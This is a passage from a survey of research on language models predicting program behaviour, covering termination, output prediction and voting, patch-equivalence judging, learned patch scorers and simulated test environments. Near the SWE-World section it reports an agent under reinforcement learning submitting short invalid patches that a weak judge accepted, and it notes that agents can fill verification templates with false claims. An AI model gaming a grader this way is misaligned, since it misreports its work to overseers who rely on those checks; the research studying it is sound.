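If `x` starts at 6, it goes to 4, 2 and 0, and the loop ends. If it starts at 5, it goes to 3 and then 1. Subtracting 2 from 1 would give -1, which `x` can't hold, so it wraps around to its largest possible value. That value is also odd, so `x` never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, identified the wrapping but still predicted that `x` must eventually reach 0.

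Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, but specialised tools can settle many practical cases. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with such tools on 2,328 C programs from the same competition. A program counted as terminating only if it stopped for every possible input.

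The competition's scoring penalizes mistakes heavily. A model earns 2 points for correctly saying that a program always stops, and 1 point for correctly saying that it may run forever, provided the model also proves it. Answering "unknown" earns nothing. A model loses 16 points for wrongly saying that a program may run forever, and 32 for wrongly saying that it always stops.

In one version of the test, the researchers took ten answers from a model and recorded "unknown" unless all of its definite verdicts agreed. With this rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third among the competition's tools, with 3,520 and 3,448 points. The rule helped weaker models most. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 225 points with single answers to 2,895 with the rule, though the model left 23% of the programs undecided, compared with 3% for GPT-5.

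Correct verdicts often came without a valid proof. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, a checking tool accepted its description of an endless path in only 41% of cases. The required format may partly explain this. On 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues asked for a simpler kind of proof, a formula for exactly those inputs that make the program run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right 87% of the time, versus 80% with the competition's format.

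Scores were also lower on longer programs here, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that do several things at once. Replacing function and variable names with neutral ones did not change the results, which is some evidence that the models had not just memorised the competition's programs.

These results concern a harder question than best-of-k selection usually raises. A candidate program only has to stop on the test inputs within the time limit, and running it with a timeout checks this directly. A timeout doesn't prove that the program would never have stopped, but a contest program that takes too long is wrong even if it would eventually have stopped.

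### When a benchmark score carries over

A high score on CRUXEval is no longer very informative about the best models. According to *Codoku* (September 2026), the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 of the benchmark's tasks, which include predicting outputs and finding inputs. GLM 5.2 worked inside OpenCode, a coding agent that can normally run programs, so the result may not measure prediction alone.

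No published study appears to have repeated the tests with altered inputs and crashes on models released since mid-2026. OpenAI now lists GPT-5.2 as a previous model, and the newest models may well do better. The closest recent evidence is *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* from October 2026, which compares models with reasoning switched on and off. Models with reasoning on did much better, but even the strongest of them was right less than 66% of the time when asked for the values of variables partway through a run.

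A benchmark score is a fair guide to how well a model will predict the output of new programs if several things stay the same. The most basic is whether the model uses reasoning. A score obtained with reasoning is a poor guide to the same model's performance without it, and whether reasoning is on by default may differ between versions. The prompt matters almost as much, particularly whether it allows the model to answer that the program crashes.

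The benchmark's questions should also be new to the model. An easy way to check this is to alter the inputs of an old benchmark and run the programs to get the new answers. A model whose score holds up, as Gemini 3 Pro's did, has passed a useful test. A sharp fall is a reason to distrust the original score, even when the cause is unclear, as it is for GPT-5.2.

Program size also matters. CRUXEval's functions have at most 13 lines, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed more than a fifth of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Anyone who wants to use predictions on programs that long needs a score from programs of similar length.

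Finally, the test should include both working and broken programs, with a separate score for each, because overall accuracy does not show how often a model accepts broken programs as correct.

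## Predicting the expected outputs when no tests are given

Selecting programs by predicted output requires an expected output to compare against. In the cases described so far, the task included one, but many requests for code include no examples. A model can make up test inputs for such a task fairly easily, but it must also work out what a correct program would return for each one.

Suppose the task is to return the second-highest price in a list, counting equal prices once, and one candidate is this function:

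```python
def second_highest(prices):
    return sorted(prices)[-2]
```

For [5, 5, 3], the program sorts the list into [3, 5, 5] and returns the second element from the end, which is 5. The task requires 3, because the two 5s count as one price. A single run would show the program's actual output, but the required output has to be worked out from the task description. Without tests, a model has to predict both outputs without confusing them. In the study of counterfeit programs, models often gave the required output when asked for the actual one.

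In one set of LiveCodeBench questions, the model sees a problem description and an input, but no program, and must give the correct output. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of answering such questions.

### Two paths and a vote

Their system, DuET, works in four steps:

1. The model outlines a solution in pseudocode, which describes an algorithm in ordinary language. It then works through the outline for the given input and states the result.
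2. Separately, the model writes another outline and translates it into Python, and the computer runs that program on the input.
3. Each path repeats this ten times. If the ten simulated results are not all the same, DuET falls back on what the model predicts directly from the problem description.
4. A weighted vote over all the outputs decides the answer.

Let O be the outputs of the real runs and Ô the simulated ones. The vote selects the output o with the largest value of

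w(o, O) · V(o, O) + w(o, Ô) · V(o, Ô).

V(o, O) is the number of outputs in O that equal o. The weight w(o, O) is 2 if every valid output in O equals o, and 1 otherwise, so a path's votes count double when they are unanimous. The same definitions apply to Ô.

The doubling rarely matters. If both paths return the same number of valid outputs, a unanimous path beats a divided one even without the doubling. It can change the winner only when the paths return different numbers of valid outputs, for example because some of the programs crashed. In tests with six models, it added 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points for two of them and nothing for the rest.

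Voting can also select a program directly. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) ran 64 candidate programs per problem on the same inputs and chose the one whose outputs agreed most with the others'. With a small Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench, this raised the success rate from 30.8% for a single attempt to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 candidates was correct on 48.9% of the problems.

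### A coding error that the vote corrects

In one of DuET's published cases, the task is to rearrange a list by swapping any two numbers that differ by no more than a given limit. Swaps may be repeated, and the aim is to get the smaller numbers as far to the left as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's outline was sound: find the groups of positions that swaps can connect, sort the numbers in each group, and put them back. The last part of its Python program is equivalent to this shorter version, with `component` holding the positions in one group:

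```python
ordered = sorted(nums[p] for p in component)
for position, number in zip(component, ordered):
    nums[position] = number
```

The program sorts the numbers but leaves their positions in the order the search found them. For example, with the list [1, 5, 3] and a limit of 2, the numbers 1 and 5 are too far apart to swap, but each can swap with 3, so all three positions belong to one group. Counting from 0, the search finds positions 0, 2 and 1, in that order. The program puts 1, 3 and 5 into those positions in turn and returns [1, 5, 3] instead of the correct [1, 3, 5]. When GPT-4 Turbo simulated its outline in the published case, it filled the positions from left to right and got the correct answer.

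Suppose seven of the ten programs contain this error, three do not, and all ten simulations return [1, 3, 5]. The wrong answer gets 7 points, and the right one gets 3 + 2 × 10 = 23. If all ten programs had the error, the two answers would tie at 20 points.

A model can make a mistake in simulation even when its code is correct. Another task asks how many digits to delete from 2245047 to make it divisible by 25. The answer is two, since deleting the last two digits leaves 22450. In its simulation, GPT-4 Turbo counted a second zero that isn't there and answered that no deletions were needed, although the program it had written for the task was correct.

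### How much the combination adds

On 442 LiveCodeBench questions, DuET with GPT-4 Turbo gave the right output 81.1% of the time. Han and colleagues report this as a gain of 13.6 points in pass@1 over the 67.5% that the same model scored on the public leaderboard. About half of the gain comes from voting, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.2% when it predicted each output ten times and the most common answer was used. Running generated code and voting on the results gave 75.5%, so combining this with direct prediction added 5.6 points.

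The next table compares the paths on the 76 most recent questions, with voting in every column.

| Model | Direct prediction | Real runs only | Simulated pseudocode only | DuET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.4% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 46.3% | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| Mistral Large | 59.2% | 55.7% | 46.3% | 67.1% |

Simulating pseudocode was no better overall than predicting the output directly, and for Mistral Large it was much worse. Combining it with running the code was still useful, presumably because the two often fail on different questions. Simulation often did better than running the generated program when the run took up to about 100 steps, and worse on longer runs.

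DuET had 20 votes per question and the single paths had 10, which may explain a little of its lead. The choice of paths seems to matter more. Combining real runs with simulated code instead of simulated pseudocode gave 77.4% on the 442 questions.

The vote can also discard a correct simulated answer. On the inputs that were hardest to answer by running code, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.2% with simulated pseudocode alone and 27.6% with DuET. The 76 questions were split into three groups, so that difference is only a few questions.

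The models and questions are from 2023 and 2024. Han and colleagues could not test newer models properly because LiveCodeBench had not updated this set of questions, so the gain may be much larger or smaller today.

### Filtering programs with predicted tests

Han and colleagues then used the predicted outputs as tests. For each problem, a model wrote 20 candidate programs and five test inputs, and DuET supplied the expected outputs. The researchers compared DuET with CodeT, an earlier method that has the model predict the expected outputs directly, and with TestChain, which gets them by running generated code. The table gives the success rate of the programs each method selected.

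| Problems and model | No filter | CodeT | TestChain | Simulated pseudocode only | DuET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, easy problems (Llama 3.1 8B) | 33.9% | 54.2% | 48.6% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (QwQ-32B) | 24.0% | 22.6% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| HumanEval (Llama 3.1 70B) | 79.2% | 84.7% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| HumanEval, larger test suite (Llama 3.1 70B) | 69.9% | 75.0% | 73.6% | 75.2% | 75.4% |

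Filtering helped greatly on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, but CodeT already provided most of that gain. DuET added 3.2 points there and 0.4 on HumanEval. On BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks use many software libraries, DuET was the only method that did better than no filtering, and by only 1.3 points. On DevEval, a set of tasks from larger software projects, DuET came first or second in every subject area, though running code alone beat it in some of the easier ones.

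TestChain's result is the most informative. Llama 3.1 8B predicted outputs more accurately by running code than by direct prediction (46.3% against 34.0% in the earlier table), but the tests it produced by running code were less useful for picking out good programs.

A wrong expected output does harm mainly when it matches the output of candidates that contain the same mistake. If it matches no candidate's output, all the candidates fail that test and their ranking stays the same. Harmful matches are likely in TestChain, because the same model writes the candidates and the programs that produce the expected outputs. Han and colleagues propose a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

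### Why DuET still needs an interpreter

DuET combines prediction with running code. One of its paths runs generated programs, and filtering then runs the candidates on the predicted tests. Its advantage disappeared when GPT-4 Turbo simulated both the code and the pseudocode instead, with the combined vote scoring 73.6%, slightly below direct prediction. DuET can therefore help when code is easy to run but nobody has supplied the right answers, though not when running code is impossible.

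An earlier system also divided the work between an interpreter and a model. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, had a model answer questions by writing a program, some of whose lines no interpreter could run. One of their examples has three lines:

```python
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")
answer += 1
```

Python runs the first line. The second fails because no function called `is_sarcastic` exists, so the model evaluates it instead, judging the phrase sarcastic and setting `answer` to 1. Python then runs the third line and gets 2.

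Chain of Code scored 84% on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 48% for Python alone and 57% when the model simulated the whole program and gave only the final answer. The model takes over only when a line fails, so Chain of Code would not catch the error in the swapping program, which runs normally but returns a wrong list. DuET can catch this error because it always uses both paths.

### When the program and the expected output are wrong together

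A model that overlooks the words "counting equal prices once" may write the `second_highest` function above and also predict 5 as the expected output for [5, 5, 3]. The program's output matches the expected output, so the program passes. Running the program would not reveal the mistake either, because it does return 5.

Han and colleagues argue that DuET's paths are unlikely to fail in the same way, since the model writes many outlines and the paths have different weaknesses. They don't count how often both paths give the same wrong output, but their results show that the paths tend to fail on the same questions. When GPT-4 Turbo's generated program passed every test input, simulated pseudocode was right 86.7% of the time. When the program failed at least one, simulated pseudocode was right 53.9% of the time. If the failures were independent, the two figures would be about equal. This doesn't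 prove that the same misreadings cause both paths to fail, because some questions are harder than others and could make both fail for different reasons.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They had 16 models write ten programs each for short Python problems from two collections, and compared randomly chosen pairs of programs on 1,000 inputs. If each input has only one right output, a disagreement means at least one of the two programs is wrong, so the chance of disagreement is at most twice the chance of error.

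Agreement between the programs is much weaker evidence that they are correct. Disagreement appeared on 69% of the problems with errors in one collection and 66% in the other. On the remaining third, the programs gave wrong outputs but the comparison found no disagreement. A few of these cases may come from ambiguous descriptions or faulty reference solutions. Writing more programs helped, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on one collection, the share of problems flagged rose from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty.

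Stronger models still make shared errors, though on a small share of easy problems. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) had three recent Gemini models write 50 programs per problem and grouped the programs by their outputs. Depending on the problems and the voting rule, the vote chose a wrong program when a correct one was available on 1.5% to 2.7% of problems on average. Across all the experiments, the paper's own rule made 119 such errors on 52 different problems, and 34 of those problems led to errors in more than one experiment. The errors are therefore mostly systematic, and a larger vote would probably not remove them.

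Wrong predicted tests can do more damage when a model uses them to repair a program than when it uses them to rank candidates. A wrong expected output that matches no candidate doesn't affect the ranking, but a model repairing a program may change correct code to match it. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that correctly listed the contents of a directory. A generated test wrongly required the list to include the directory's own name, so the model added a made-up entry. The program then passed the generated test but failed the real one.

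Letting the model revise its tests as well as its code reduces this danger but does not remove the shared misreading. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models write tests first, then the program, and correct both after real runs. Most of the programs that failed the final check had passed the model's own tests. When the team ran those tests on a correct program, some failed, so their expected outputs were wrong. Others passed but were too weak to expose the fault.

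Precise task descriptions may make shared misreadings rare. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from detailed specifications, five times each. All 15 final programs passed the hidden tests, so the study found no shared misreadings and couldn't test whether a second model would catch one. Tests by a fresh copy of the same model caught 95.4% of the faults that the researchers planted, while the original model's tests and GPT-5.5's tests each caught 85.1%.

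When the fresh copy wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, it also listed points the specification left open. It found at least one in 91% of runs. Voting cannot settle such points. If the price task had not explained how to count equal prices, 3 and 5 would both be defensible answers for [5, 5, 3], and only the person who set the task could say which was right.

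## Judging software patches without running the test suite

A contest program is short enough for a model to read in full. Most professional programming consists of making changes, called *patches*, to large existing projects, where the effect of a few edited lines can depend on code in many other files.

Researchers usually study patches with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Each task has two kinds of test. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass and must keep passing, so they can catch a patch that breaks something else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test. Sun and colleagues assembled a similar collection of 16,550 tasks, in which the average fix changes 19 lines and has to pass 44 tests, 42 of them pass-to-pass.

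Running those tests requires a working installation of the project and its dependencies. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) studied whether an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools, could predict the results by reading the code instead.

### Comparing two patches

Ugare and Chandra gave the agent two patches for the same task and asked whether both would get the same result on every test. This question is narrower than whether the patches behave identically on all possible inputs, which no method can decide in general. If one patch is a known correct fix, the answer also shows whether the other is correct.

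The agent had up to 100 steps to search and read the project, including its tests. It could not run the project, because the dependencies were not installed, but it could write and run small scripts to check how Python behaves in general.

With the standard prompt, the agent reasoned freely and ended with yes or no. The researchers compared this with *semi-formal reasoning*, in which the agent fills in a template:

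1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each fail-to-pass test, trace the code and say whether the test passes with the first patch and whether it passes with the second. Do the same for any pass-to-pass test that the patches could affect differently.
3. Consider unusual inputs, but only those that the tests really use.
4. To claim that the patches differ, give a counterexample: a named test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, and the reason. To claim that they are equivalent, explain why no such test exists.
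5. Draw the conclusion from the results listed above.

The agent therefore has to predict individual test results before it reaches a verdict. But nothing checks what it writes, so it could fill every field with false claims. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) adds an automatic check that the agent has supplied an analysis, with cited lines of code, for each test it sampled. An agent that accepts a patch must also account for the tests it did not trace, because approval is easy to assert. Such a check can confirm that the evidence is present, but not that the agent has understood it.

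### A local function called format

One of the pairs comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A method called `y` should return the last two digits of a date's year, but it went wrong for years before 1000. Two agents wrote these fixes:

```python
# Patch 1
def y(self):
    return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]

# Patch 2
def y(self):
    return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

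For the year 476, Patch 2 takes the remainder after division by 100 and returns "76". Patch 1 seems to return the same string by padding the number to "0476" with Python's built-in `format` function and keeping the last two characters with `[-2:]`. Without the template, Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned this way and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

However, the same file in Django defines its own function called `format`:

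```python
def format(value, format_string):
    df = DateFormat(value)
    return df.format(format_string)
```

Python looks for a name in the current function first, then in the file, and then among its built-in functions. Patch 1 therefore calls Django's `format`, which expects a date but receives the number 476. The "d" in "04d" stands for the day of the month there, so the code tries to look up the day of 476 and crashes. The test for years before 1000 fails with Patch 1 and passes with Patch 2.

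When the agent used the template, it searched for the definition of `format`, found the local one and gave this test as its counterexample. When it reasoned freely, it assumed that `format` had its usual meaning, so it did the arithmetic correctly but for a function that the patch never calls. Models made similar mistakes with counterfeit programs when they relied on what a familiar name usually means.

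### How accurate the verdicts were

Ugare and Chandra built a deliberately hard set of 170 pairs of patches written by various agents. In some pairs the patches look alike but only one passes the tests, and in the others both pass. Claude Opus 4.5 scored as follows.

| Prompt | All pairs | Equivalent pairs | Different pairs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 10.1 |
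| Template | 88.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 28.2 |

The template nearly halved the errors but took 2.8 times as many steps. The percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 different pairs. On those counts, the agent wrongly called 22 equivalent pairs different without the template and 7 with it, and missed 15 real differences without it and 12 with it. So the template mainly prevented false rejections, although in the Django example it exposed a broken patch.

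*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found the opposite for short programs, where more elaborate prompts made models reject more correct code. The requirement to name a failing test may explain the difference. A model can object to almost anything if it only has to explain its verdict, but a specific failing test is harder to invent.

The second experiment was closer to practical use. Claude models compared each of 200 patches with the project's own fix. An agent running on Gemini 3 Pro had written the patches, and half of them were correct.

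| What the model does | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the task and both patches, answers once | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also reads the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explores the project, reasons freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explores the project, uses the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A simple measure of text similarity between the two patches scored 73%, which overstates how well it works because the researchers chose the cut-off that did best on these same patches. Exploring the project helped Opus only when it also had the template.

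The agent that reached 93.0% had a correct solution to compare against and could read the tests that decide the outcome, so the result does not show that a model can verify its own work from scratch. A programmer with a new bug report has neither the solution nor the tests. The setting is closer to training coding agents, where past bugs have known fixes and many thousands of attempts need grading. Ugare and Chandra propose that use and acknowledge that needing the tests limits the method. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which there are no reliable tests. Its system checks a single patch by reconstructing the problem that the patch would solve.

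The template's benefit also depended on the model and the task. On 15 questions about unfamiliar code, it raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0% and Sonnet's only from 84.2% to 84.8%. On 90 bugs in Java projects, the share for which Opus found every faulty location within five guesses rose from 43.3% to 47.8%, while Sonnet's share fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

### The errors that remain

Opus made 14 errors on the 200 patches when it used the template. Ugare and Chandra found three main causes:

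- The agent assumed what a function does without tracing it, despite the instructions.
- It guessed the behaviour of an outside library from the names of its functions, because it could not read the library's code.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

A careful trace can also lead to a confident wrong answer. One of the 15 code questions asked whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, correctly found a case in which the directory could be empty, and answered that the check was necessary. The check was redundant, because code that runs later already handles an empty directory. The answer received 57% of the marks. Every function the agent described was relevant, and nothing in the answer would have shown a reader that the agent had stopped tracing one step too early.

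### What an approval is worth

As with short programs, the share of approvals that are correct depends on how many of the patches are good. On the hard pairs, the agent with the template correctly approved 93.0% of equivalent patches and wrongly approved 17.1% of non-equivalent ones. Suppose it judges 1,000 patches at those rates, comparing each with a known correct fix.

| Good patches among 1,000 | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Approvals that are right |
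|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 465 | 86 | 84% |
| 200 | 186 | 137 | 58% |
| 62 | 58 | 161 | 26% |

The last row is relevant to training because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that Sun and colleagues trained, solved only 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified at the start. If a judge with these error rates graded patches from a model like that, about three-quarters of the patches it approved would be bad.

These figures are only illustrative, and probably pessimistic, because the researchers picked pairs that are hard to tell apart. They are also imprecise, because the 17.1% comes from 12 mistakes on 70 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 28%, which would put the 58% between 46% and 70%.

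Ugare and Chandra do not say how many of the agent's 14 errors on the 200 ordinary patches were approvals of bad patches. If all of them were, the agent approved 14% of the bad patches, and 64% of its approvals would be right when one patch in five is good. If none were, all of its approvals would be right.

### Training a model to score patches

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to judge patches without a known fix or the task's tests. They trained it on about 100,000 attempts by coding agents, each labelled by whether its patch had passed the real tests. The model reads the whole log of an attempt and the final patch, and predicts whether the agent solved the task. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" as opposed to "no".

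The log contains real output from the commands the agent ran, which can include tests. Scoring involves no execution, but it benefits from those earlier runs and could not replace them.

Using a learned score to choose among 32 attempts raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Choosing by running model-written tests gave at most 54.6% and 67.6%. A learned score can therefore be more useful than execution if the tests are poor.

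The scores are much less reliable for individual patches. Between a random successful attempt and a random failed one, the model scored the failed one higher about 22% of the time for Flash and 23% for Max. Best-of-k selection can still work despite many such errors, because it only needs a good attempt to score highest. But when the scorer is weak, each additional candidate is another chance for a bad patch to get a high score. Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew.

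Scoring errors do more harm when training a coding agent than when choosing the best of its k attempts, because every score influences what the agent learns. Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that improved best-of-k selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was steady with one but collapsed with the other, which was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones overall and matched the real success rates about a third as well. Combining the final model's scores with real tests worked best, producing an agent that solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for real tests alone.

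### Simulating the whole environment

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid running the project's code both while the agent works and when its patch is graded. In their system, SWE-World, commands that only read or edit files run normally. When the agent tries to run the project's code, a model predicts the printed output, any error message and whether the command succeeds. After the agent submits its patch, another model simulates the test run, reporting which tests pass and giving a final verdict.

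Both models were trained on records of real runs. Both receive the correct fix and another model's analysis of the bug, which was based on that fix. The virtual test runner also receives the tests. The agent does not receive the fix, the analysis or the tests directly.

Even with that help, the larger virtual test runner was right about only 77.0% of patches. It recognised 80.7% of the good ones, and 78.0% of its approvals were correct. These figures imply that it approved about 27% of the bad patches. Opus did much better with similar information in the experiment on 200 patches, but those patches were different, and Opus could also explore the project.

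Simulated command output partly replaced real output. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the tasks with real output and 60.2% with simulated output. It solved 59.4% when the output was simulated by GLM-4.7, a general model without the simulator's special training.

SWE-World worked better as a source of training examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 52.2% after training on 5,700 attempts made with simulated output, and 51.4% after training on the same number made with real output. Reinforcement learning against the simulation raised the best version to 55.0%.

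Choosing the best of eight attempts with the virtual test runner gave 68.2%, compared with 59.4% and 59.6% for two earlier scoring models. The comparison is uneven because the virtual test runner is designed to see the correct fix and the tests, while the other two score attempts from the agent's log. The 68.2% result therefore couldn't be achieved on bugs with no known fix.

The three designs differ most in what the judge has to work with:

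| | Ugare and Chandra (200 patches) | Shum and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known correct fix | Yes | No | Yes |
| The task's tests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Real output from the agent's own runs | No | Yes | No |
| Special training of the judge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Same or different | Score from 0 to 1 | Test report and verdict |

Sun and colleagues also found that an agent can exploit a weak judge. They trained one version of the virtual test runner to give its verdict without written reasoning, which made it much less accurate. After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning against it, the agent began submitting short, invalid patches that the judge marked as correct. Reinforcement learning rewards any patch the judge accepts, so wrongly accepted patches tend to become more common. The judge's error rate may therefore be higher when an agent trains against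 it than when it is measured on ordinary patches. Ugare and Chandra suggest using their verdicts as a training signal, but they have not tested this.

### What agents lose when they cannot run code

Running the code may matter less when an agent is writing a patch than when someone is judging it. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench and prevented them from running the project in some trials. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 63% without running code and 64% with unlimited runs. Across two commercial agents, the average difference was 1.25 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens and about half as much time when it couldn't run code.

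The agents' own tests seem to have been the weak point. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed patches had passed the checks the agents ran themselves. Lin and colleagues found these failures only by running the official tests on every patch.

Together with the SWE-World results, this raises the possibility that simulated output is worse than none. Lin's agents scored about one point lower without real output, while the MiniMax agent scored eight points lower when simulated output replaced it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agents and tasks differed and Sun and colleagues did not test an agent with no output at all. Harm from simulated output would be consistent with the repair loops in which untrained models damaged their own correct programs by acting on bad predictions.

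### Code that the judge cannot see

Some mistakes about patches are not failures of reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, point out that a piece of a program may not have a definite behaviour until someone supplies the rest. Their example is a short function in C, given here with clearer names:

```c
int first_after_reset(struct Record *r) {
    int *numbers = r->values;
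    memset(r, 0, sizeof(struct Record));
    return numbers[0];
}
```

The function receives a record `r`, saves the address of its list of numbers `values`, fills the record with zeros using `memset`, and returns the first number in the list. Whether it always returns 0 depends on how the record is defined elsewhere. If the numbers are stored inside the record, `memset` overwrites them and the function always returns 0. If the record contains only the address of numbers stored outside it, `memset` erases that address but not the numbers, so the function can return any number.

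Liu and colleagues call each way of filling in the missing code a *completion*. Whether a judgment about a fragment is correct depends on which completions one is willing to consider, and a model's output usually omits its assumptions about them. One reasonable completion in which a bug occurs is enough to support a claim that the code has that bug, but a claim that the code is safe has to hold in every reasonable completion.

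The same asymmetry applies to patches. One failing test is enough to reject one, but an approval depends on every test and all the unseen code they reach. This may be part of why the template helped less with false acceptances. An agent can meet the demand for a counterexample with one good trace, but no single trace can show that a counterexample doesn't exist.

Letting the agent fetch more files reduces the problem, but Liu and colleagues argue that the agent must still stop reading at some point and make assumptions about the rest. For Ugare and Chandra's agent, one stopping point was the edge of the project. A search could find the local `format` function because it was in Django's own code. If Patch 1 had called a function from an outside library that the researchers had not installed, the agent would have had to guess what it did from its name, as happened in some of the agent's remaining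 errors.

One remedy is to make the assumptions explicit. Liu and colleagues built a tool, WitGen, that asks a model to write the missing code under which a claimed bug would occur, and then runs the result. It succeeded for 43 of 50 real security flaws. Of 27 false claims, it found nothing for 16 and produced unrealistic completions for the other 11. In one of these, two parts of a program run at once, which never happens in the real program. All 11 unrealistic completions disappeared when the researchers added the missing facts to the prompt by hand, but they already knew which facts were missing because the software's developers or the original test set-up had supplied them.

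WitGen also needs to run code, although a small test program is usually easier to run than a whole project. The simplest way to improve a judge that only reads code is to give it the source code of the exact library versions the project uses. Downloading these libraries is much easier than getting them all to work together. The judge still doesn't see what the program gets from its environment when it runs, such as operating system settings or database contents.

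## Predicting the results of machine learning experiments

Running candidate programs takes the most computing time when each one trains a model. The tasks in MLE-Bench come from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent writes a program that loads the data, trains a model and writes a file of answers. The agent can't see the test data that decides its final grade, so the program sets aside part of the training data and measures the model's accuracy on that part. The agent uses this *validation score* to decide which programs are worth improving.

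To predict a validation score, a model has to judge how well a method suits the data, as an experienced engineer would. Nobody can work out the score by tracing the program, because training takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps on data that the reader hasn't seen. Crashes are easier to predict, since the cause is often visible in the code.

### Picking the better of two programs

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell which of two working programs will do better. They collected 895 programs that two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, wrote for 26 MLE-Bench tasks, and formed 18,438 pairs from them.

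The model's input was the task, both programs and a report on the data. GPT-5.1 wrote a script to compute statistics on the data, a person checked that the script ran without errors, and GPT-5.1 then wrote the report as a prose description of the results. If only 8.5% of the examples were positive, for instance, the report included a warning that plain accuracy would be a poor measure.

DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the more complex program scored 50.8%. On a smaller set of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.7% with the code alone and 61.3% when it also had a report on the task's data. With a report that didn't match the task, it scored 56.8%, so the improvement came from the report's information about the data.

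One task was to mark salt deposits in 101 by 101 pixel seismic images. The first program used a large vision model that needed 224 by 224 pixel images, and the second used a simpler network that kept the original size. The predicting model correctly chose the second, explaining that enlarging the images would blur the fine detail. But a convincing explanation like this doesn't show that a model's predictions are reliable. Over all 880 pairs of programs for this task, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 54.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 57.9%.

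Accuracy varied between tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.4% on matching phrases from patents but 38.7% on predicting types of forest, which is worse than guessing. Longer lists of programs were also harder to rank. Given five programs, the model put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

Even when both programs were run, the one with the better validation score did better on the hidden test data in only 72.2% of pairs, partly because a program can suit the validation data by luck. DeepSeek-V3.2's predictions beat guessing by about half as much as these validation scores did, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

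### Predicting first and running the winner

Zheng and colleagues built these comparisons into an agent called ForeAgent. In each round of improvement, it writes ten new versions of a program and compares them in pairs, using a confidence threshold of 0.7. It then runs the winner and continues from the real result.

In tests on five scientific tasks, with three 12-hour runs on each, ForeAgent beat 73.9% of the human competitors on average, compared with 69.5% for AIDE. It also reached its best results about six times as fast. About four-fifths of the gain came from one task, recognising cacti in aerial photographs, where ForeAgent beat 87.7% of competitors and AIDE beat 69.8%. ForeAgent did slightly worse than AIDE on one task and matched it on two.

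When ForeAgent ran the best two programs in each round instead of one, its average fell to 64.2%, below AIDE's. The researchers attribute this to noisy validation scores, but with so few runs, both this loss and the original gain could be largely due to chance.

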